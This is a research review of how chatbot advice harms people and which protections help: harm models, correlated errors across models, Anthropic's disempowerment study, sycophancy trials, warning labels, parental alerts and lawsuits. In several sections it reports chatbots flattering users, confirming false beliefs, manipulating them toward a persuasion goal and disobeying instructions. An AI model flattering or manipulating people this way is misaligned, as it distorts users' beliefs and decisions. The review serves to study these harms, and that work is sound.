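Tests like this can show what a chatbot writes to someone who expresses extremist views, but not whether its replies make anyone more extreme, because the analysts didn't hold those views. A real user might be persuaded, argue back or lose interest. Testing Arya on people who are drawn to extremism would be unethical, so the best evidence will probably have to come from the chat histories of people who chose to use it.

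## What does resilience mean for a whole population?

A population is resilient to bad chatbot advice if the advice does little damage and people recover from the damage it does. Researchers can estimate how many people ask chatbots about serious matters and, roughly, how often the answers are bad. Hardly anyone measures how often somebody catches a bad answer in time, so nobody can say how resilient any country is.

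### Four meanings of resilience

Suppose a thousand people with a sudden, severe headache ask a chatbot what to do. Four things could keep them safe:

- The chatbot gives fewer harmful replies.
- People resist harmful replies, perhaps because they know that such a headache can be an emergency.
- Other people or institutions catch the mistake.
- People who reach hospital late still recover, and the company fixes the fault before it harms anyone else.

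*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changing an AI system, or restricting who can use it, from adaptation, which means reducing the damage that existing systems do. Making a chatbot give fewer harmful replies belongs to the first category. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

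They describe three kinds of adaptation. Their own examples concern elections, cyberattacks and AI systems that take over important decisions, but the scheme also fits the headache:

| | What it reduces | Faked election videos | The headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Risky uses of AI | Make election interference a crime | A nurse answers the phone quickly, so the young man never asks a chatbot |
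| Defend | Harm from those uses | Teach the public to question what they see | His flatmate spots the danger and calls an ambulance |
| Remedy | Damage that follows the first harm | Rerun the election | A surgeon operates as soon as he arrives, hours late |

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting. A resilient society identifies risks, chooses responses, carries them out, checks whether they worked and starts again. A country where chatbots did little harm this year might not be resilient in this sense, since it may just have been lucky. AISI's four tasks, from mapping AI use to testing safeguards, follow much the same cycle.

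The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, written for grant applicants, also excludes work on the AI model itself. It lists research on helping people trust legitimate content as in scope, but not research on making a model's answers more factual. This makes sense for models that anyone can copy and alter, since no single company can make those safe. It makes less sense for chatbot advice, because most people use products that a company can change quickly. The model of resilience below therefore includes the quality of the chatbot's replies.

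### A simple model of harm

This is an illustration with made-up numbers, not an estimate:

harm = people asking × share of bad answers × share who act on them × share nobody catches in time

Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about something serious and 2% get a bad answer. Of those, 60% act on it, and in half of those cases nobody catches the mistake in time. Then 10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 60,000 people come to harm.

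Halving any one factor halves the harm to 30,000, and halving all four reduces it to 3,750. But the four changes have different side effects:

| Factor | Before | After | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asking | 10 million | 5 million | Millions miss out on good answers, or ask someone worse |
| Bad answers | 2% | 1% | People trust the chatbot more and check it less |
| People who act on bad answers | 60% | 30% | People ignore good advice too |
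| Mistakes nobody catches | 50% | 25% | Doctors and helplines have more work |

Helping people tell which answers to doubt would be much better than making them distrust chatbots in general. In this example, 9.8 million people get good answers, and if 60% act on them, 5.9 million follow good advice. A warning that made people half as likely to follow any chatbot advice would save 30,000 people from harm but lead 2.9 million to ignore good advice.

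The factors also affect one another. Suppose a company cuts the share of bad answers from 2% to 1%, and people respond by trusting the chatbot more. If 80% of the people who get a bad answer now act on it, and 80% of those mistakes go uncaught, the number of people harmed is 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 64,000, which is slightly more than before the improvement.

Trust may not respond that strongly. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, a series of absurd replies made no clear difference to how far people followed the next sensible-looking one, so people may pay little attention to a chatbot's track record. But F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 users in the US and UK by a company that sells security software, found that 35.5% already rarely or never check answers that sound confident.

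The factors are also linked because a doctor may miss the same cases that a chatbot gets wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 cases are hard, and that the chatbot and the doctor each get 10 of the hard cases wrong and all the easy ones right. Each then has an error rate of 10%. If their errors were unrelated, the doctor would miss about one of the chatbot's ten mistakes. Because both make errors only on the hard cases, the doctor would miss about five.

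*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives reasons to expect doctors and AI models to make some different mistakes and some of the same ones. Doctors make more mistakes when they are exhausted, while a model's accuracy can change when the same facts come in a different order. But models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may also pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors. Finding out how well a doctor catches a chatbot's mistakes requires testing both on the same cases.

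### What the total hides

A total of 60,000 doesn't show how badly anyone was hurt. Perhaps 59,940 people wasted some money or an afternoon, and 60 died. A company could then halve the total by fixing only trivial errors, and 60 people would still die. Most trials would also be too small to detect those deaths.

The total also doesn't show who came to harm. Suppose one million of the 10 million people live alone and have no regular doctor, and 95% of the mistakes they act on go uncaught, compared with 45% for everyone else. The average is still 50%, but the isolated people have a 1.14% chance of harm and the others have a 0.54% chance.

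If the isolated people also described their symptoms less clearly and got bad answers twice as often, their risk would be more than four times everyone else's, because disadvantages multiply when they affect the same people. A national average could therefore improve while the most isolated people became worse off.

### When millions of people get the same wrong answer

Much of the world now consults the same few chatbots. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) cites figures from the web analytics company StatCounter, in which one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. By these figures, two uses chosen at random would involve the same provider about two-thirds of the time.

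Shared errors needn't increase the average harm, but they make bad years worse. Suppose there are ten equally popular chatbots. Each has a one-in-ten chance every year of developing a serious fault that harms 10,000 of its users. The faults could arise separately, or all ten chatbots could share the same weakness and fail together:

| People harmed in a year | Chance if faults are separate | Chance if the fault is shared |
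|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 0% |
| 20,000 | 19% | 0% |
| 30,000–90,000 | 7% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Average | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose hospitals can treat up to 30,000 extra patients a year. With separate faults, they could treat everyone in about 99 years out of 100. With a shared fault, in one year out of ten they would get more than three times as many extra patients as they could treat. The shared fault could then cause more harm on average, because some people would wait too long for treatment.

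Shared faults may at least be easier to notice and fix. A hundred thousand people with the same complaint would attract attention quickly, and if their chatbots ran on the same model, one correction could protect them all.

There is good evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

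Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. But this measure exaggerates how alike the models are. The error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), and the outcome is the same for every model. If one model always answered 40% and another always answered 60%, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though they never agreed.

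Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch, and found none. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and skilled forecasters are probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot.

A formula shows why consulting more chatbots may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied trading decisions. They separated each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value from the rest of its behaviour. If this remaining part has variance σ² in each of N models, and an average correlation of ρ between models, then

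variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of models, N, grows, because their independent quirks cancel out, but the second term stays the same. In a test of seven models on 64 scenarios, the second term was about half of σ². If the same were true of errors in advice, averaging the answers of a hundred chatbots would be about as good as averaging two independent ones.

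Acting alike isn't always bad. When Ross and colleagues added language models to a simulated market, prices moved closer to the asset's true value. The benefit vanished when every model read false commentary claiming that the asset was worth much less than it seemed. In a market made up only of these models, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. Similar chatbots could help a country if they all gave correct advice about a new disease, but they could do great damage if they all relied on the same false report.

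Some philosophers think the danger of relying on one system is overstated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the common comparison to planting a single crop, which one disease could wipe out, isn't enough to show that using one algorithm everywhere is bad. The paper is mainly about algorithms that decide who gets opportunities, and it questions the claim that sharing one makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere.

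Chatbot users also don't all get the same errors, even when they use the same product. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o gave the two people with the headache conflicting advice, which was dangerous for one of them, but such inconsistency makes it less likely that everyone gets the wrong answer at once.

### Attempts to measure harm at scale

The largest attempt to measure one kind of harm comes mostly from researchers at Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone:

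- Distorting beliefs, for example by confirming that the person's family is spying on them.
- Replacing the person's own values, for example by deciding for them whether their partner is a bad person.
- Taking over actions, for example by writing every message in a romance for the person to send word for word.

One language model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem was potential to distort beliefs, found in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

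These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and have similar users, though they expect rates to differ between products. The figure also counts conversations, not people.

The problems were most common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software. When the chatbot distorted beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what the person already thought, and rarely by inventing something new.

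Besides the potential for harm, the researchers looked for signs in the conversation that harm had occurred, such as someone regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may not go back and tell the chatbot, and someone with a false belief doesn't know it is false.

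But the ratings are rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so a conversation that a person would call moderate could be rated severe and still count toward that 95%. Such mistakes matter most for the rarest categories.

The team studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to disempower rose, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

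Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with the potential to disempower them. This is another reason the factors in the simple model aren't independent, since people may be especially likely to act on a bad answer if they like it. It also means a company can't rely on user ratings to find these problems.

Incident databases cover many companies but are much less systematic. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that labels press reports as AI incidents or hazards and adds AI-generated summaries. One entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), covers a study that documented nearly 700 cases. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure the number of cases, and it may rise only because journalists have become more interested.

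Repeated national surveys are best at tracking how many people use chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a Pew survey from this year in which 64% of American teenagers used them. Surveys could also track harm, but people who received bad advice may not know it was bad.

### Which indicators exist and which are missing

| What a country needs to know | What exists | What is missing |
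|---|---|---|
| How many people ask | National surveys and some company records | The same questions every year, including about people who ask for someone else |
| How often answers are bad | Tests of models, donated chat histories and the Claude study | A regular, independent sample of real conversations from every major company |
| How often people act on bad answers | Trials and surveys about advice in general | Repeated measurements of what people do after wrong advice |
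| How often someone catches the mistake | Surveys of who later saw a doctor | Hospital, bank or helpline records that mention chatbot advice |
| How well people recover | Individual cases and complaints | How long faults take to fix, and what happens to the people they harmed |

The AI Security Institute's guidance notes similar gaps for medical and legal advice. Public bodies lacked information on how much people used AI for such advice, and had no standard measure of whether people relied on AI appropriately.

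Emergency departments could collect some of the missing data by asking a random sample of patients whether they had consulted a chatbot and what it advised. They would need to record patients who came in sooner because of a chatbot as well as those who came in later. The survey would still miss people who died at home or never sought help.

Other useful indicators already exist but have nothing to do with AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a society's vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. Its indicators are designed for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. For chatbot advice, the equivalents might be how many people have no regular doctor, how long a nurse phone line takes to answer, and whether companies must report serious harm.

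Gandhi and colleagues applied their framework to Australia and found weaknesses, such as gaps in preparation for health emergencies. But they couldn't say whether the country was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. A country that measured everything in the table above would have the same problem, though it could tell whether it was improving.

### Does resilience let companies off the hook?

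Critics worry that governments and companies will use the word "resilience" to make the public responsible for coping with bad products. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, acknowledge this objection and note that technology companies have appealed to resilience when arguing against regulation. Many users already feel responsible, and 89.5% of users in F-Secure's survey said that it is up to them to check a chatbot.

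The objection applies especially to chatbots. In the simple model, halving the share of bad answers prevents as much harm as halving the share of people who act on them, but different people do the work. If 10 million people each spent two minutes checking an answer, that would take about 333,000 hours, or roughly 185 years of full-time work, and 98% of them would find nothing wrong. A company may be able to fix the fault that causes the bad answers once for everyone.

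Companies have too little reason to invest in resilience if other people pay for the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that developers bear only some of the potential costs of their systems, and that everyone tends to underinvest in resilience because the benefits are spread widely. It lists legal liability, insurance and tax credits among the ways governments could change this.

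Simons and colleagues reply to the objection by measuring what companies themselves contribute. Their method covers how widely a company spreads a risky product and whether it helps users notice failures and recover from them. They tried it on Microsoft's public documents about AI agents. Such documents can show what a company has promised, but an outsider would need other evidence to check whether it kept those promises.

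Resilience also doesn't have to mean training individuals. Technology experts surveyed for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) urged an "institutions-first" approach. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to safer AI systems, not a replacement for them. Talk of resilience hasn't prevented regulation so far, either. US states passed 16 chatbot laws this year, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services.

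The best argument for resilience is that safer products can't prevent all the harm. Bernardi and colleagues expect more developers to be able to build powerful models, and some will release them without safeguards. Even a careful company's chatbot will sometimes give wrong advice about a headache, and whether the user is harmed may then depend on whether they can reach a nurse by phone.

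## Which protections reduce harm?

The best-supported protection is to change the chatbot itself, particularly by making it flatter people less. Warnings can make people harder to persuade, but in a large trial they did little to reduce the effects of flattery. Companies have also added features such as break reminders and parental alerts, but there is much less evidence on whether these prevent harm.

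### Changing how the model replies

A simple instruction can make a model less sycophantic. Stanford reports that Cheng's team made models more critical by telling them to begin with the words "wait a minute". This probably works because a model that starts with doubt is more likely to continue with it.

The three-week trial of flattery suggests that such changes would help, since people who used a neutral chatbot were more satisfied with their social lives than people who used a flattering one. The drawback for companies is that many users prefer flattery. A chatbot can also object too much, for example by arguing a violent husband's side to the woman who is leaving him.

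Chatbot answers can also include expressions of uncertainty. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. It also reports that explanations raised people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while links to sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

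Expressing doubt helps only if the chatbot does it more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 10 wrong and expresses doubt about 20. If eight of the wrong answers are among those 20, someone who checks only the doubtful answers will catch eight mistakes. If the chatbot expresses doubt at random, the same amount of checking will catch about two.

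### Asking first and giving one clear next step

*CARE-Bench*, published in August 2026, tests whether models recognise when the best reply to a patient is a question. It uses 500 cases rebuilt from medical consultations and similar sources, and reveals each patient's information in up to three steps. In one case, a woman first describes abdominal pain and frequent urination. She then says that a clinic found blood in her urine and that she nearly faints whenever she stands. These details mean she needs care that day.

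At each step, the model should do one of four things. The team tested 11 models on 269 steps, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. These are the average shares of correct replies:

| Right next step | Patient's words only | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for missing information | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Advise self-care or monitoring | 54.7% | 45.3% |
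| Recommend non-urgent care | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Recommend urgent care | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The instruction improved the overall scores of 10 of the 11 models, but largely by making them more likely to recommend seeing a doctor. That helps people who need one, but it also sends more people who could have stayed at home to the clinic.

The side effects differed between models. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases, down from 15.7%, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that needed only self-care or a question, up from 43.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary referrals instead fell from 61.8% to 35.0%, while the share of urgent cases it missed rose from 15.7% to 23.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall score with the instruction, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose a model that missed nearly a quarter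 of urgent cases.

Some of the improvement may come from the test's cutoff of roughly 225 words, which may have shortened 14.3% of replies without the instruction but only 4.0% with it. Chatbots often ask their questions at the end, so the cutoff could have removed the question the test was meant to detect. However, a patient who feels faint might also stop reading there.

A chatbot also has to ask the right question. When Hua and colleagues told models to ask questions before giving advice, the models still didn't find out that the vomiting patient had diabetes.

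*Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested prompts modelled on how people make decisions in uncertain situations. One prompt told the model to look for a familiar pattern, choose an action, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. Another told it to start with a hypothesis and revise it if the facts didn't fit. The study used ten ChatGPT models and 45 real cases from a website where people ask doctors questions.

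Accuracy rose from 63.3% with an ordinary prompt to 67.6% and 66.7% with the two new prompts. Most of the gain came from self-care cases, where accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8% and 24.6%. But 30 of the 45 cases needed a non-urgent appointment, so a chatbot that told everyone to see a doctor within a week would also have scored 66.7%, while missing both emergencies in the test. The new prompts seem to make models less likely to send everyone to a doctor, but two emergencies are far too few to show that this is safe.

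### Safety instructions and filters

Telling a model to be careful may achieve little. In AISI's trial, safety instructions slightly reduced how many suggestions the chatbot made, but they made no clear difference to the number of harmful replies or to how often people followed advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting has a limited effect on safety. However, GPT-4o produced so few harmful replies that the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement.

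The trial's filter worked more directly, by stopping potentially harmful replies from reaching 22 people. But a filter can stop only the harm it recognises, and it will sometimes replace a good answer with a worse one.

### Using what the chatbot already knows

A chatbot could check each reply against what the user has told it before. In most of the high-risk conversations Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had already mentioned the fact that made the advice dangerous, such as an ulcer or an operation. ChatGPT used such information to adapt its tone and content, but didn't add the warnings or referrals the user needed.

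A check like this could also prevent unnecessary warnings. Given the user's history, the LLM judge lowered its rating to low-risk for 5.6–9.9% of the conversations it had first rated high-risk. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella only re-rated old replies and didn't build a chatbot that runs the check, so their study doesn't show how much harm it would prevent. Memory can also make bad advice more dangerous, since people in AISI's trial were slightly more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that had background information about them.

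The main drawback is the loss of privacy. To protect someone with an eating disorder from advice to fast, a company has to record the disorder and take it into account whenever she asks about food. It would have to do the same with pregnancies, suicide attempts and medicines, most of which would never affect a later answer. A data breach could then expose a summary of her health, which a thief could use more easily than years of scattered chats.

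Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on a user's device, expire, or remain under her control. Each option has a weakness. Keeping the profile on her phone protects it from an attack on the company, but not from a controlling partner who knows her passcode. A profile that expires after a year might lose the record of an old operation that still makes heavy lifting dangerous. If she can delete entries, she may remove an embarrassing one that would have protected her.

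### Features around the conversation

Many protections act on the product rather than the model's advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 with several of them, including break reminders, notices that ChatGPT is an AI tool, and alerts for parents. It also tries to predict users' ages from clues such as when they are active and what they discuss. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports these results:

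| Protection | What the testers found |
|---|---|
| Alerts to parents | None from more than a dozen new accounts that explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating |
| Referral to crisis support | Missing in more than one in four cases that needed it |
| Age prediction | Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 |
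| Refusal of explicit sexual role-play | Worked |

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That could explain the missing alerts, but it wouldn't obviously explain the missing crisis referrals, which don't require a parent's account. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

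The testers did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI may have had reason to wait for more evidence, because alerts about rare events produce many false alarms. Suppose parents link a million teenagers' accounts and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate for all users. If the system catches 90% of those teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will send 1,350 correct alerts and nearly 10,000 false ones. Waiting for a pattern would reduce the false alarms, but the system would miss a teenager who is serious the first time they mention suicide.

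Even a correct alert to parents can do harm if a teenager confided in the chatbot because home isn't safe. If the user has named a friend or relative as a trusted contact, the company can alert that person instead. Adults can use this feature too, and it might help someone who has told only a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts. But it works only if the person names someone before the crisis and the system recognises the danger.

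Crisis referrals are easy to count in chatbot transcripts, but the transcripts don't show whether users called the helpline. Researchers could give some users a helpline number, others a button that dials it, and others help with writing to a friend, then compare how many in each group reach a person. Everyone would get some help, so this would raise fewer ethical problems than a trial that withheld support from some users.

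Companies could test break reminders by varying how often users see them and measuring sleep, time with friends and distress, as well as time in the app. A reminder might help someone stop role-playing at two in the morning, but its timing matters because it might feel like a rejection to someone who has just written that they want to die.

There is better evidence about notices that a chatbot is a machine, and it is discouraging. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" above some conversations but not others. The banner made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the chatbot or were affected by it. Most participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI. The notice also doesn't contradict some troubled users' belief that their companion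 is a conscious AI.

### Do warnings improve people's judgement?

A good warning should make people follow bad advice less often without making them ignore good advice. Suppose people follow 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice. If a warning reduces these rates to 60% and 40%, people have become more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. If they still follow 80% of good advice but only 40% of bad advice, their judgement has improved.

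Warnings about chatbots can lower trust in the health information they give without clearly improving people's judgement. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to see either an ordinary disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and health-specific cards reduced it more than general ones. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

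The cards were associated with greater confidence among people who already knew more about AI and less confidence among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking. After seeing the cards, people still preferred chatbots to web searches for emotional companionship.

More confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, though. Among people who saw only the ordinary disclaimer, those who understood language models least were the most confident about when to rely on them. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether anyone got better at spotting bad answers, so the cards may have improved people's judgement or only made them warier of all answers.

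Ordinary disclaimers may reassure some people. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small study of 52 people, some participants took a disclaimer as a sign that the company was being open with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested labels about flattery. Their 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot, instructed to take their side, about a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version that also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

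Both labels reduced people's trust and their desire to use the chatbot again by about 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither clearly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The labels may still have helped a little, since the plausible range includes a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt.

One possible explanation is that people felt just as understood with the labels as without them. A compliment can still be pleasant when you know it's insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels could give a false sense of protection, which would be especially bad if companies used them as an excuse to keep the flattery.

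### Warnings about persuasion

Warnings worked better against political persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt a chatbot to persuade, and that it may present only one side. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the chatbot's influence by 48%. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no clear difference beyond the general warning.

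The warning halved the chatbots' influence, a change of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in AI generally didn't clearly fall, which suggests that people weren't simply rejecting everything. But every chatbot in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the results don't show whether the warning would also make people ignore a chatbot that was correcting a dangerous mistake.

Flagging manipulation as it happens may work even better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw manipulative tactics flagged on screen during the conversation moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, 78% less than the 15.3 points for people who saw no flags. The flags didn't affect how confident people were in their beliefs afterwards.

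Manipulation is hard to flag accurately in ordinary conversations. The LLM judge in Google DeepMind's manipulation study often disagreed with human labels on harder examples. A similar tool might flag a truthful warning about smoking as an appeal to fear, and people could learn to ignore either the smoking warning or the tool. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard warnings that interrupted another task.

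### Practice and teaching

Inoculation is meant to prepare people for manipulation. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961. People see a weakened example of a trick, learn how it works, and practise resisting it. In a lesson about false deadlines, they might see an advertisement claiming that an investment offer closes tonight, then look for the same trick in a conversation with a chatbot.

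The best evidence that training can improve judgement comes from research on inoculation. *AI Watchdog* cites an analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them distrust everything. Most of that evidence comes from static material such as social media posts. Conversations with a chatbot are probably harder to judge, because the chatbot can mix useful and manipulative messages and the person has to respond as the conversation goes on.

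People can also learn to recognise a manipulation technique without getting better at recognising false claims. In five other studies, with 7,286 people, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but they got better at judging what was true only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. A chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose in a calm tone, and learning to notice emotional language wouldn't help people catch that error.

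General lessons about AI have had mixed results. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who acted out how a language model learns scored higher on AI literacy than a control group. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson helped students better manage their chatbot use in a science task. But it cites a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson didn't reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

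Training users can also improve the advice they get. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that when people started with worse answers, the chatbot gave them worse advice, apparently because it copied their reasoning. Teaching people about AI and how to write prompts reduced the copying but didn't eliminate it.

People taught by a chatbot may not learn to manage without it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged misinformation more accurately while a chatbot helped them, but their accuracy without help declined over four weeks. The decline also appeared within single sessions, so fatigue may explain part of it. A course that aims to make people less dependent on chatbots should at least test them without one.

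### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation took effect in February 2025. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and set August 2026 as the start date for this requirement. Such notices protect people from mistaking an AI for a human, but the banner trial suggests that they won't make the AI's advice less influential.

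California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion services to have a plan for responding to suicidal users, including referral to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law requires some common protections that no one has yet shown to prevent harm. This may be reasonable for precautions that are easy to carry out, as long as lawmakers change the requirements if better evidence arrives.

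Britain's Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content, so some one-to-one chatbots fell outside it. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties can cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, but bad advice about a headache or a pension usually isn't illegal.

Courts may also force companies to change their products. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states coordinated their suits and used the same outside lawyers (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

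Eight U.S. states have sued OpenAI, mainly accusing it of calling ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, particularly to children, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also say it makes users dependent through sycophancy and by imitating human emotion. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, impose penalties and award damages.

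OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said no system can be perfect and that rules should apply to the whole industry. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) points out that the incidents in the suits may all predate ChatGPT for Teens, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

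The states' allegations are still unproven and rest largely on consumer protection law, which covers what a company told its customers as well as what its product did. OpenAI could therefore reduce some of its legal risk by making more modest claims and adding more disclaimers, without making ChatGPT any safer. Court-ordered changes to the product would probably help users more. Meta set a recent precedent in August, when it agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with nearly every state.

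The suits could also produce evidence that researchers lack. Each side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant internal records from the other, and OpenAI's might show how often ChatGPT's crisis referrals and parental alerts worked. The public may never see those records if OpenAI settles early or the court seals them.
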